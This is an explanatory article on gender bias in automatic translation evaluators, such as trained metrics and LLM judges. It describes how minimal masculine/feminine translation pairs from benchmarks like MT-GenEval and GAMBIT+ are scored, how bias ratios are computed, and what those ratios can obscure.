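# Gender bias in automatic translation evaluation: quality metrics and LLM judges across languages

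## What does it mean for a translation evaluator to be gender-biased?

Bilingual readers are slow and expensive, so developers of machine translation now score its output mostly with evaluators, programs that score translations automatically. An evaluator is gender-biased if it scores masculine, feminine and gender-neutral wordings differently when the text gives no reason to, or if it misses gender errors more often for one gender than for another. Researchers have documented gender bias in translation systems extensively but have paid much less attention to it in evaluators, as Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues noted in *GAMBIT+* (2025), a set of test cases for evaluators.

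### How translations get their scores

Most sentences have too many good translations to list in advance, so human judgment is the standard for every automatic score. In direct assessment, a rater uses a slider to rate a translation from 0 to 100. The method is quick and needs little training, but ratings vary a lot between raters and don't show what is wrong with the translation.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is slower and more explicit. A rater, usually a professional translator, highlights each error in a segment (a sentence or short passage) and labels it with a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. A formula then turns the errors into a score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which a major error adds 5 points, a minor error adds 1, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyze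 scores 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

The choice of evaluation method can change how translations rank. Freitag and colleagues had professionals apply MQM to ten English–German translations of the same 2020 test set, three of them by humans. The human translations ranked in the top three, although the original 0–100 ratings had put one of them last. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a now widely used compromise in which raters mark errors as minor or major, without categories, and then give a score from 0 to 100. Results also depend on the annotators. Two groups who followed this procedure on the same material marked an average of 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment.

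Automatic evaluators differ mainly in what they take as input. Reference-based metrics compare a translation with a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. BLEU, which *xCOMET* (2023) described as still the most widely used metric, counts the word sequences that the two share, and chrF counts shared character sequences. If the human translator chose a masculine noun, a feminine version matches less of the reference and scores lower, even when the source allows either gender.

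Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. One of the two kinds of program that do this is the trained metric, a neural model fitted to human quality ratings. COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX are the usual examples, though some versions also accept a reference. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents the newest MetricX, which starts from Google's open-weight language model Gemma 3 and is fitted to both direct-assessment and MQM scores. If the raters tended to mark down feminine forms, a metric fitted to their scores would probably do so too.

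An LLM judge is a general large language model that a user prompts to score, compare or label texts, usually without further training. GEMBA is a family of such prompts for translation. In its direct-assessment version, the model gives a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means "no meaning preserved" and 100 means "perfect meaning and grammar". In GEMBA-MQM, the prompt includes three worked examples and the model lists the translation's errors (*MQM-APE*, 2024). *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) lists known weaknesses of LLM judges that are unrelated to gender: sensitivity to the order of the candidates, higher scores for a model's own output, and scores that change with the wording of the prompt.

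| Evaluator | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment (human) | Translation, with the source or a reference | 0–100 |
| MQM (human) | Source and translation, in document context | List of errors, converted to 0 (perfect) to 25 |
| BLEU, chrF | Translation and reference | Degree of overlap |
| COMET-22 (trained) | Source, translation and reference | 0–1 |
| COMETKiwi 22 and 23 (trained, QE) | Source and translation | 0–1 |
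| MetricX 23 in its QE version (trained) | Source and translation | 0 (no errors) to 25 |
| LLM judge with the GEMBA direct-assessment prompt | Source and translation | 0–100 |

Developers and researchers trust these programs to the extent that their scores agree with human ones. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, tests this agreement. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given a plain prompt and no reference, was among the best at ranking whole translation systems, with an agreement of 0.849 where 1 is perfect. On individual segments it reached only 0.489, while chrF, which just counts shared characters, reached 0.554. The segment result matters for gender because a masculine and a feminine translation often differ by one word in one sentence, and an evaluator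 can rank systems well but still handle that word badly. The same report lists systematic gender bias among the major weaknesses of current evaluators.

### Gender in the source and in the translation

English rarely marks a person's gender outside pronouns and a few nouns. In languages with grammatical gender, such as Italian, Spanish, German, Russian and Arabic, nouns, adjectives and often verbs take masculine or feminine forms, and for people the form normally follows the person's gender. For example, an Italian translation of "Tymoshenko has worked as a practicing economist and academic" can begin "Tymoshenko ha lavorato come economista e" without expressing gender, since *economista* is the same for a man and a woman. The next word can be *accademico*, which presents Tymoshenko as a man, or *accademica*, which presents Tymoshenko as a woman. To avoid the choice, a translator can write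 *in università* ("at a university"), which expresses no gender. Translators can produce gender-neutral translations through this kind of rewording or with newly coined pronouns and word endings.

The English sentence is a gender-ambiguous source because it gives no cue to the person's gender, so the masculine, feminine and neutral versions are all valid. Adding "In her thirties" at the start makes it gender-explicit, and *accademico* becomes a mistake. The cue can also be in a neighboring sentence, so the same sentence may be ambiguous alone and explicit in its paragraph. Only words count as cues here. The surname Tymoshenko has the same form for men and women, so an evaluator given only the sentence can't determine the person's gender from the text, even though many readers will think of Yulia Tymoshenko, the former prime minister of Ukraine.

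*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2026) argues that a translation model should be confident when only one translation is correct and uncertain when the input is ambiguous. The equivalent for an evaluator is to score the valid gendered forms alike when the source doesn't specify gender, and to mark down the wrong form when it does.

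### The two-part definition

Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Watching the Watchers*, turned this into a definition. They wrote it for QE, where no reference can tip the balance toward one form. An evaluator is biased if it does either of the following when the text concerns a human being:

- It systematically gives one gender form higher scores than the others when no word in the source discloses the person's gender.
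- It fails to detect the correct form when such words are present, and fails disproportionately for one gender.

Under this definition, bias is a systematic preference, so a single odd score does not qualify. An evaluator that misses wrong genders equally often for men and women is inaccurate, but not biased in this sense. Even a program that ignored word endings entirely would count as unbiased, because it would never prefer one form over another and would miss errors at the same rate for both. The definition therefore needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy.

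Italian speakers conventionally use the masculine for people whose gender is unknown, but this is a weak reason to reject equal scores for ambiguous sources. The convention could explain a preference for the masculine, since human raters might find it more natural and a metric fitted to their ratings would reproduce ordinary usage. But Tymoshenko is a particular person, not an unspecified member of a group, and the feminine sentence is just as faithful to the English. Zaranis and colleagues worry that evaluators reward conformity to social norms in this way, on top of quality. The convention also doesn't justify preferring the masculine when the source uses "she".

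Bias is harder to judge when a translation is gender-neutral. Zaranis and colleagues hold that when the source is ambiguous, an evaluator should ideally score neutral translations above gendered ones, and at least equal to them, because they keep the meaning without adding a gender. But a neutral rewording can change more than gender. Translating "academic" as *in università* ("at a university") replaces the person's profession with their workplace. A slightly lower score for the neutral version may reflect that loss, so it is weaker evidence of bias than a gap between *accademico* and *accademica*, which differ by one letter.

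### The Tymoshenko example

The sentence comes from *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of gender accuracy in translation from English into eight languages. Zaranis and colleagues scored the three Italian versions with xCOMET XL, a large version of the xCOMET metric. They then rescored the masculine and feminine versions with the preceding sentence included, which refers to Tymoshenko as "she".

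| Italian version | Score without context | Score with context |
|---|---|---|
| *accademica* (feminine) | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| *accademico* (masculine) | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| *in università* (neutral) | 0.95 | – |

Without the context, an MQM rater would mark neither gendered ending as an error, so the two versions would tie. xCOMET XL scored the feminine version 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. With the context, the rater would mark *accademico* as an error but not *accademica*. The metric's scores moved in that direction, with the feminine version gaining 0.06 and the masculine version losing 0.07. The pronoun may not account for all of this change, since adding any text can shift a score. The gap shrank to 0.02, but the masculine version still scored higher, even though the context had made it wrong.

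This example covers only one sentence and one metric, so it cannot establish bias under either part of the definition. Showing a systematic preference takes many sentences, and showing unequal failure also takes matching sentences about men, to see whether the metric does better on them. Zaranis and colleagues ran such tests on 11 QE evaluators and found significant bias in most of them.

### Biased systems, biased evaluators and bias detectors

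A translation system is gender-biased if its translations are biased. *ConGA* (2026), which presents a scheme for annotating gender by hand, found that language models translating from English into Italian tended to default to the masculine. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) built a test of how models translate neutral words for occupations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. They concluded that gender bias is still deeply rooted in current models.

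An evaluator is gender-biased if its scores are biased, regardless of who produced the translations. Professional translators wrote the masculine and feminine references in *MT-GenEval*, so a score gap between those references cannot come from a translation system. When both the system and the evaluator are biased, the scores can hide the system's bias. For example, an evaluator that favors the masculine *accademico* will give high scores to a system that always writes it. Evaluator bias can instead make a fair system look biased. Murillo and colleagues also built a dataset for testing whether translations into Basque are worse when the text is about a woman. That test needs a quality score, and an evaluator that marked down sentences about women would make those translations seem worse even if they were equally good.

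Some researchers use an evaluator to detect bias rather than to score quality. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025), for example, gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a reference, a machine translation and a list of bias types that can include gender, and asks for a yes-or-no answer with reasons. A detector can miss real bias or report bias that isn't there, and it may make these mistakes at different rates for different gender groups (differential error). Its prompt may also omit information it needs. This one leaves out the source sentence, so the judge can identify a masculine translation where the reference is feminine, but it cannot check whether the source specified the gender. Accuracy at scoring quality does not prove that a model can detect bias, and a model that labels gender well may still give skewed quality scores.

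### Who bears the cost

The harm comes from what people do with the scores. Zaranis and colleagues describe two examples. If developers use a biased evaluator to choose which translations to keep, they discard feminine sentences of equal quality, and women appear less often in the text that remains. Systems tuned with such scores may also produce mostly masculine translations, which women who use them then have to spend extra time and effort correcting.

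## How is gender bias in an evaluator measured?

Researchers test an evaluator for gender bias by comparing the scores it gives to a minimal pair, which is two translations of the same source that differ only in gender. For example, one translation of the Tymoshenko sentence uses *accademica* and the other uses *accademico*. A full test repeats the comparison on hundreds or thousands of pairs.

### The minimal-pair protocol

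The procedure that Zaranis and colleagues applied to 11 evaluators has five steps:

1. Choose source sentences about people. To test for an undue preference, the source must leave the person's gender open. To test whether the evaluator notices a wrong gender, the source or a neighboring sentence must state it.
2. Obtain a masculine and a feminine translation of each source, identical except for the words that mark gender.
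3. Score both translations with the same evaluator and the same settings.
4. Compare the scores. They should be equal if the source leaves gender open, and the correct form should score higher if the source states it.
5. Test whether the result over all pairs differs from the ideal by more than chance would explain.

The two versions of a translation differ only in their gendered words, so any difference in score must come from those words. Zaranis and colleagues also used human translations, which makes it unlikely that one version is a worse translation than the other.

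The gendered words can still differ in more than gender. One Italian pair describes a woman who led work brigades as *la brigadiera capo* in one version and *il brigadiere capo* in the other. *Brigadiera* is much rarer than *brigadiere*, and an evaluator might give lower scores to rare words of any kind. The feminine version would then lose points for its rarity rather than its gender, which might require a different remedy. Scoring pairs of equally correct synonyms, one common and one rare, would show how much of a gap comes from rarity.

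Step 3 takes extra work for some evaluators. LLM judges reply in words, so Zaranis and colleagues wrote a program to extract the score from each reply. Trained metrics normally take one sentence at a time, but when the source states gender only in the preceding sentence, the metric needs that sentence too. The researchers therefore placed the preceding sentence in front of both the source and the translation. In one version, they left the sentence added to the translation in English, so the metric received text that began in English and continued in Italian. In the other, they translated it with NLLB-200 3.3B, an open translation model, which could introduce gender errors of its own. Neither input resembles the metrics' training data, so some of the errors may come from the unusual format.

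For step 5, Zaranis and colleagues used a t-test to check whether the average ratio of feminine to masculine scores differs from 1. For error rates they used a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test sentences many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies. They called a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Testing 11 evaluators in eight languages at that threshold would produce about four significant results even if no evaluator were biased, so one significant result in one language is weak evidence of bias.

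With a very large test set, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Filandrianos and colleagues used 8,771 pairs per language pair in GAMBIT+ and found a significant difference for every metric and language. This shows that the differences exist, but not that they are large enough to matter.

Translation systems rarely produce minimal pairs. To get closer to normal use, Zaranis and colleagues used Google Translate to translate masculine and feminine versions of the same English sentences. They discarded a pair if either translation had the wrong gender or the two fell into different BLEU quality bands, which left about half of the pairs. The remaining translations can still differ in wording unrelated to gender, so this test is more realistic but less controlled than one that uses minimal pairs.

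### The test sets

Much of the evidence comes from MT-GenEval, which has two parts. For one part, the contextual subset, Currey and colleagues collected English Wikipedia sentences that mention a profession but contain no gendered words or common first names. Annotators confirmed that each sentence mentions exactly one person and does not indicate the person's gender, but that at least one of the two preceding sentences does. Half the people are women, and the professions include stereotypically female, stereotypically male and neutral ones.

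Professional translators wrote a correct version of each sentence and a contrasting version with the other gender. For example, a sentence about a librarian hit by a car begins *El bibliotecario es luego atropellado* in one Spanish version and *La bibliotecaria es luego atropellada* in the other. Both versions are valid on their own, but only the masculine one is valid after the preceding sentence, which calls the librarian "him". The same pairs can therefore test both parts of the definition of bias.

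In the counterfactual subset, the sentence itself indicates the gender, and the source changes along with the translation. Annotators rewrote sentences about women to be about men, and vice versa. Translators then translated each original and edited the result to fit the rewritten source. Some edits replace whole words, such as "nuns" with "monks". An evaluator can reject *moines* ("monks") as a translation of "nuns" because it is the wrong word, without using grammatical gender. Error rates on this subset are therefore probably lower than on pairs that differ only in word endings.

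The labels in MT-GenEval are good but imperfect, so some apparent evaluator errors may be mistakes in the test set. When Currey and colleagues checked 600 contextual sources, the rate at which human raters accepted the gender in the correct translation ranged from 91.4% for Portuguese to 98.3% for French. Each figure is the higher of two raters' acceptance rates, and agreement between the two was poor in French, Hindi and Russian.

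Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024) found in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* that about half of the MT-GenEval sources contained people of ambiguous gender whom the original annotators had not marked. But their definition of ambiguity is broad and includes an "I" whose gender does not affect the translation, so many of these omissions may be harmless.

*GATE* has more varied sentences. Besides professions, it covers sentences such as "I am tired", which becomes *Estoy cansada* or *Estoy cansado* in Spanish. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023) created it to test programs that turn a masculine translation into a feminine one or the reverse. Linguists who were native speakers of Spanish, French or Italian found or wrote English sentences with ambiguous gender, then translated them with as few differences as possible between the gendered versions. Zaranis and colleagues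 used the sentences with a single ambiguous person, about 1,500 per language.

The linguists chose GATE's sentences to be difficult and diverse, so an average score gap on GATE does not estimate the gap in ordinary text. GATE's rules also differ from MT-GenEval's. They allow animals, which fall outside a definition of bias about human beings, and they treat the name of a well-known public figure as a gender cue, so the Tymoshenko sentence might count as gender-explicit.

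For gender-neutral translation, the main resource is mGeNTE. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, took English sentences and their translations from European Parliament proceedings, and professional translators added neutral versions. Set-N is the half of mGeNTE in which the English leaves gender open. It has 750 sentences for each of four languages, and Zaranis and colleagues used the Italian, Spanish and German ones. (The LLM judge that accompanies mGeNTE labels translations as gendered or neutral and plays no part in this test.)

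The paired translations in mGeNTE don't always differ only in gender, because neutral wording often requires rephrasing. One English source begins "Pensioners are in favour". The gendered Spanish version is *Los pensionistas están a favor*, while the neutral one is *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* ("there are pensioners who are in favour"). The neutral version changes the meaning, because it refers to only some pensioners rather than pensioners in general. Neutral wording also depends on the translator. When several translators neutralized the same 200 sentences, their versions were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language.

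GAMBIT+ is much larger and uses short texts instead of single sentences. Its English sources come from GAMBIT, a collection that *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) used to study bias in translation systems. Each text is a story, news report, statement, conversation or presentation that mentions an occupation without revealing the person's gender. The texts cover every occupation at the most detailed level of ISCO-08, the International Labour Organization's standard classification, so researchers can compare an evaluator's scores for plumbers with its scores for midwives. Filandrianos and colleagues added versions of the sources in Turkish and Finnish, which have no grammatical gender, and translated the texts into 11 languages that do.

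The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 translated each text with the occupation in one gender, then produced the version with the other gender in a fresh conversation. The researchers removed a text from all languages if its two versions were identical in any language, which reduced the set from 9,805 texts to 8,771. They describe the second step as an edit of the first translation, but the prompt they print is an instruction to translate the English again. If they used that prompt, words unrelated to gender could also have changed.

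To look for such changes, the researchers gave 10% of the pairs to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked whether the gender of the occupation was the only difference. The share of "yes" answers ranged from 86.75% for Icelandic to 98.38% for Portuguese. The researchers then reviewed about 100 of the pairs it had flagged and found that most had no real error. The model had flagged adjectives and other words that have to change to agree with the occupation. They also found its "yes" answers accurate, so the true share of clean pairs is probably higher than these percentages.

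The check can still miss errors. The writer and the checker come from the same model family and may overlook the same mistakes. The checker was also given only the two translations, so it couldn't detect when both departed from the source. In the Icelandic versions of a sentence about a professor, one translation adds *Herra* ("Mr") and the other *Frú* ("Mrs"), while the English has no title. The word for the occupation has the same form in both, so the evaluator's scores for that pair depend on how it scores the added titles.

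| Test set | Sources | Size | Target languages | Who produced the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-GenEval, contextual | English Wikipedia | Up to 1,100 sentences per language | Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish | Professional translators |
| MT-GenEval, counterfactual | English Wikipedia, with rewritten versions | 300 pairs of sources per language | Same eight | Professional translators |
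| GATE, one ambiguous person | English sentences that linguists found or wrote | 1,501 Spanish, 1,550 French, 1,507 Italian | Spanish, French, Italian | Native-speaker linguists |
| mGeNTE Set-N | European Parliament proceedings in English | 750 sentences per language | German, Greek, Italian, Spanish | Parliament translations, plus neutral versions by professional translators |
| GAMBIT+ | Short texts in English, Turkish and Finnish | 8,771 texts for each of 33 language pairs | Arabic, Czech, French, Greek, Icelandic, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Serbian, Spanish, Ukrainian | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 |

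### From scores to measures of bias

In the formulas below, Q(s, F) is the score that an evaluator gives to the feminine translation F of a source s, and Q(s, M) is its score for the masculine translation. For ambiguous sources, Zaranis and colleagues calculate this for each pair and average the results:

Feminine-to-masculine score ratio = Q(s, F) / Q(s, M)

If the feminine version scores 0.81 and the masculine version 0.84, the ratio is 0.81 / 0.84 = 0.964. The feminine version scores 3.6% lower, and a ratio of 1 would mean no preference. The measure for neutral translations has the same form, with N for the neutral version and G for the gendered one:

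Neutral-to-gendered score ratio = Q(s, N) / Q(s, G)

Under Zaranis and colleagues' standard, this ratio should be at least 1. But the gendered versions in Set-N are mostly masculine forms that refer to mixed or unknown groups, so the ratio largely compares neutral with masculine. In the Tymoshenko example, the neutral version scored 0.95, the masculine 0.98 and the feminine 0.83, so the ratio is 0.97 against the masculine version and 1.14 against the feminine one. A ratio below 1 on mGeNTE therefore doesn't show that neutral translations score below feminine ones.

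When the source states the gender, one of the two translations is wrong, and the evaluator makes an error if it does not score the correct one higher. A tie counts as an error because the evaluator has not identified the correct form.

Error rate = number of errors / number of sources

Φ = error rate on feminine sources / error rate on masculine sources

Suppose an evaluator makes 12 errors on 100 feminine sources and 6 errors on 100 masculine sources. Its overall error rate is 18 / 200 = 0.09. Φ is 0.12 / 0.06 = 2, so the evaluator makes errors twice as often on feminine sources as on masculine ones.

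Filandrianos and colleagues use differences instead of ratios:

Absolute difference = |Q(s, M) − Q(s, F)|

Normalized difference = absolute difference / R × 100%

R is the difference between the metric's highest and lowest observed values on GAMBIT+. Scores of 0.81 and 0.84 have an absolute difference of 0.03. If the metric's values ran from 0.60 to 0.90, R would be 0.30 and the normalized difference would be 10%. Dividing by R makes it possible to compare metrics that use different scales.

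A longer text can contain several gendered words, and each may affect the score. Filandrianos and colleagues therefore calculate gender density, which is the number of words that differ between the two versions divided by the versions' average length in words. The Italian version of the professor sentence has 14 words, of which two differ (*Il Professore* and *La Professoressa*), so its gender density is 0.14. Score differences tended to grow with gender density for every metric, which makes a difference on a GAMBIT+ text hard to compare with one on an MT-GenEval sentence.

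### Where the measures can mislead

Ties can make a biased evaluator look fair when they count as errors in Φ. If the evaluator with 12 and 6 errors also tied on another 80 sources of each gender, its error rates would rise to 0.92 and 0.86, and Φ would fall from 2 to 1.07. The evaluator would still choose the wrong form twice as often for women.

Φ, the ratio of the feminine error rate to the masculine one, can obscure a large gap in accuracy when both rates are high. Zaranis and colleagues prompted Mistral 7B, a small open-weight language model, as a judge, and it gave tied scores to 85% of the contextual pairs even with the preceding sentence included. Its error rates were 0.96 on feminine sources and 0.79 on masculine ones, for a Φ of 1.22, which they described as balanced. But an error rate cannot exceed 1, so with 0.79 on masculine sources the highest possible Φ was 1.27. The model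 was correct on 21% of masculine sources and only 4% of feminine ones. Reports of Φ should therefore include the error rates for both genders and a separate count of ties.

When errors are rare, a few sentences can double Φ, the ratio of feminine to masculine error rates. Averaging Φ across languages can then exaggerate the disparity. With translated context, COMETKiwi 22 had average error rates of 0.28 on feminine sources and 0.10 on masculine ones, a ratio of 2.8. Zaranis and colleagues report a Φ of 6.68 for the same test because they calculated Φ separately for each of eight languages, from 0.81 in Arabic to 10.82 in Russian, and averaged the results. Languages with very few masculine errors strongly affect this average. Both figures show more errors on feminine sources, but only 2.8 is the ratio of the average error rates.

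Score ratios depend on the scale. A gap of 0.03 gives a ratio of 0.964 when the scores are 0.81 and 0.84, but 0.925 when they are 0.37 and 0.40. Raw ratios can mislead with MetricX 23, whose scores run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. If the feminine version scored 2 and the masculine version 1, the raw ratio would be 2 and would seem to favor the feminine version, although it scored worse. Zaranis and colleagues avoided this by converting each raw score to 1 − score / 25. The two scores become 0.92 and 0.96, and the ratio is 0.958.

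The conversion corrects the direction but also pushes the scores of good translations close to 1. In this example, doubling the error score lowers the ratio by only about 4%. A ratio near 1 for MetricX may therefore partly reflect its scale, so ranking it against COMETKiwi by ratio alone is risky. LLM judges have a similar problem because they mostly give round scores such as 90 or 95. If a judge gave the feminine version 90 instead of 95 in one pair out of ten and scored both versions equally in the rest, the average ratio would be 0.995. It would be fairer to compare each evaluator's gap with the amount it deducts for a known minor error.

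Absolute differences don't show which gender an evaluator prefers. If one evaluator always scores the feminine version 0.02 lower, and another scores it 0.02 lower in half of the pairs and 0.02 higher in the other half, both have an average absolute difference of 0.02, but only the first consistently favors the masculine. The second might be reacting randomly to changes in wording, or it might favor the masculine for plumbers and the feminine for midwives. Signed differences for each occupation can separate these cases, and Filandrianos and colleagues report the direction in their analysis by occupation.

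The normalized differences, which divide the average difference between paired scores by a range R, are probably not comparable across metrics. UvA-MT, a metric that uses a language model's uncertainty as a sign of translation quality, has an average difference of 0.1314 and a published R of 0.126, which gives a normalized difference of 104.29%. If R were the range of individual scores, the normalized difference could not exceed 100%, because no two scores can be further apart than the lowest and highest. R is probably a range of averages, which would be narrower than the range of individual scores by a different amount for each metric.

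Rankings by normalized difference are unreliable. The standard MetricX-25 has a larger absolute difference than its QE version (0.615 against 0.571) but a smaller normalized one (7.45% against 11.93%), because its divisor, R, is larger. If the two versions use the same scale, as seems likely, the choice of divisor alone reverses their order.

The same problem affects comparisons between source languages. Filandrianos and colleagues found larger average differences with English sources than with Finnish or Turkish ones for ten of the 11 target languages, and much larger ones for seven of them. They suggested that gender marking in English might be responsible. But the averages combine all the metrics, including UvA-MT, which ran only on English sources. For translation into Arabic, the average is 25.39% from English and 16.82% from Finnish. If the other nine metrics also averaged 16.82% from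 English, a UvA-MT figure of 102.5% would raise the average to 25.39%. UvA-MT's overall figure is close to 102.5%, so it could account for the whole gap.

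## Which gender form do trained metrics prefer when the source leaves gender open?

Most trained metrics score the masculine version of a translation higher when the source leaves the person's gender open. The gap is often 1% or 2% of the score, but it reaches almost 10% for one metric in French. The evidence comes from three studies of metrics released between 2022 and 2025.

### Masculine and feminine versions of one sentence

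Zaranis and colleagues tested seven trained metrics: COMETKiwi 22, COMETKiwi 23 XL and XXL, xCOMET XL and XXL, and MetricX 23 L and XL (the letters stand for model size). They used the minimal pairs from MT-GenEval's contextual subset and left out the neighboring sentence that states the gender. Of the 56 combinations of metric and target language, only MetricX 23 in German showed no significant difference between the masculine and feminine versions. Most of the others scored the masculine version higher. Results on the GATE sentences were similar in Spanish, French and Italian.

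*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on four trained metrics, which served as baselines for a method of correcting bias. Two of them, MetricX 24 L and XL, are newer than those in the earlier study. All 24 feminine-to-masculine score ratios were below 1, so the feminine version scored lower on average.

| Target language | COMETKiwi 22 | COMETKiwi 23 XL | MetricX 24 L | MetricX 24 XL |
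|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.9783 | 0.9028 | 0.9714 | 0.9701 |
| Italian | 0.9791 | 0.9261 | 0.9782 | 0.9816 |
| Spanish | 0.9832 | 0.9398 | 0.9804 | 0.9802 |
| Arabic | 0.9851 | 0.9841 | 0.9623 | 0.9943 |
| Hindi | 0.9909 | 0.9840 | 0.9945 | 0.9989 |
| German | 0.9937 | 0.9906 | 0.9911 | 0.9986 |

COMETKiwi 23 XL had a ratio of 0.9028 in French, so a feminine version would score 0.72 if the masculine version scored 0.80. MetricX 24 XL had a ratio of 0.9989 in Hindi, which would make the two scores almost identical.

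The ratios are mostly lower in Spanish, French and Italian, but the test sentences could be the reason. Jang and colleagues used both GATE and MT-GenEval, but GATE covers only those three languages, so the Arabic, German and Hindi figures must come from MT-GenEval. GATE includes very short sentences such as *Estoy cansada* ("I am tired"), where the gendered word is half of the translation and can strongly affect the score.

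Zaranis and colleagues found that masculine preference grew with model size in the COMETKiwi family, from 22 to 23 XL and again to 23 XXL. Jang and colleagues' results are consistent with the first increase, since 23 XL has a lower ratio than 22 in all six languages. But COMETKiwi 22 and 23 are different releases, so only the comparison between XL and XXL isolates size. The ratio could also fall without a stronger preference if the larger models spread their scores more widely.

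Size does not have this effect in every family. MetricX 24 XL was closer to parity than the smaller MetricX 24 L in four of the six languages, and the two were almost level in Spanish and French.

MetricX 23 was generally the closest to parity in Zaranis and colleagues' test, though converting its error scores pushes its ratios toward 1, which represents parity. The 2024 version has no clear advantage, and MetricX 24 L was further from parity than COMETKiwi 22 in every language except Hindi.

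### The GAMBIT+ results from WMT 2025

The largest test took place at WMT in 2025. The organizers sent GAMBIT+ to the teams that had entered metrics in the evaluation task and ran a few baseline metrics themselves. Filandrianos and colleagues analyzed the scores of ten metrics. They left out an eleventh, sentinel-src, because it uses only the source and so gives both translations the same score.

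The ten include COMETKiwi 22 and two versions of MetricX-25. BaseCOMET and rankedCOMET come from a team that built on a 2022 metric. Polycand-1, Polycand-2 and Polyic-3 belong to COMET-poly, a family designed to use information beyond the translation being scored, such as other translations of the same source. Sentinel-cand uses only the translation. The tenth is UvA-MT.

Scores for the masculine and feminine versions differed significantly for every metric in every language. The table gives each metric's average absolute difference, which counts gaps in both directions, and the range Filandrianos and colleagues observed. The last column shows how closely the gap follows gender density, the share of words that differ between the two versions.

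| Metric | Average absolute difference | Observed values | Correlation with gender density (English sources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25 | 0.6151 | −12.494 to −4.234 | 0.02 |
| MetricX-25-QE | 0.5711 | −8.253 to −3.467 | 0.06 |
| COMETKiwi 22 | 0.0100 | 0.623 to 0.865 | 0.17 |
| baseCOMET | 0.0058 | 0.435 to 0.567 | 0.20 |
| rankedCOMET | 0.0455 | 0.468 to 0.532 | 0.09 |
| Polycand-1 | 0.6023 | 76.655 to 92.839 | 0.18 |
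| Polycand-2 | 0.8590 | 68.230 to 93.779 | 0.17 |
| Polyic-3 | 0.6197 | 74.547 to 94.533 | 0.12 |
| UvA-MT | 0.1314 | −0.521 to −0.395 | 0.47 |
| sentinel-cand | 0.0559 | −0.237 to 0.339 | 0.02 |

Filandrianos and colleagues conclude from the correlations that metrics penalize or reward gender cumulatively, so that each additional gendered word widens the gap. The correlations are positive and significant for all ten metrics, but most are weak. A correlation of 0.20 means gender density accounts for about 4% of the variation in the gap. Only UvA-MT has a substantial correlation, at 0.47, or about 22% of the variation.

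### How large the gaps are in practice

MetricX-25's average difference of 0.62 is equivalent to about three-fifths of a minor error, although neither version in a pair contains a gender error. This comparison assumes that MetricX-25 uses MetricX's usual scale from 0 to 25 with the sign reversed, as its negative values suggest. That scale is modeled on MQM, in which a minor error carries a penalty of 1 point.

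COMETKiwi 22 has a smaller gap in GAMBIT+, averaging 0.0100, or 1.2% to 1.6% of its observed scores. This is close to the 0.6% to 2.2% that Jang and colleagues found for the same metric on single sentences. The GAMBIT+ average measures the size of the differences regardless of which version scored higher, so the masculine version's average advantage is at most 0.0100 and probably smaller.

Developers often filter training data by discarding translations below a minimum score, so another way to judge the size of the preference is to compare how many masculine and feminine translations would pass. Zaranis and colleagues applied a typical cutoff of 0.8 to COMETKiwi 23 XXL's scores for Italian, and 75% of masculine versions passed but only 63% of feminine ones, although the two sets are equally good. This would leave 84 feminine sentences for every 100 masculine ones. COMETKiwi 23 XXL has the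 strongest masculine preference of the COMETKiwi models, so the loss would usually be smaller with COMETKiwi 22.

When a program uses scores to choose between two versions of a translation that differ only in gender, even a tiny gap can decide the outcome. If the masculine version always scores 0.001 higher, the program will choose it every time. The same gap would have almost no effect if the program instead accepted every translation above a cutoff score.

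### Differences between languages

Filandrianos and colleagues averaged the normalized differences of all metrics for each pair of languages.

| Target language | English source | Finnish source | Turkish source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 25.39% | 16.82% | 18.09% |
| Icelandic | 26.10% | 16.62% | 16.55% |
| Russian | 25.63% | 16.38% | 15.49% |
| Czech | 22.57% | 13.38% | 13.76% |
| Ukrainian | 21.64% | 12.93% | 12.90% |
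| Italian | 22.14% | 12.59% | 12.27% |
| Serbian | 20.17% | 11.64% | 11.68% |
| Spanish | 11.79% | 12.32% | 12.32% |
| Portuguese | 11.62% | 11.41% | 11.58% |
| Greek | 11.55% | 10.89% | 10.97% |
| French | 9.47% | 8.95% | 9.13% |

UvA-MT ran only on English sources, which probably explains why English has higher averages in other target languages as well as in Arabic. The average is 8.5 to 9.6 percentage points higher for English than for Finnish in seven target languages, but differs by less than 1 point in Spanish, Portuguese, Greek and French. This would happen if the averages included UvA-MT for those seven languages but not for the other four. To produce the seven increases, UvA-MT's normalized difference would have to average 104.7%, which is very close to its published figure of 104.29%. However, this explanation is only inferred from the numbers, and Filandrianos and colleagues write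 that UvA-MT covered every target language.

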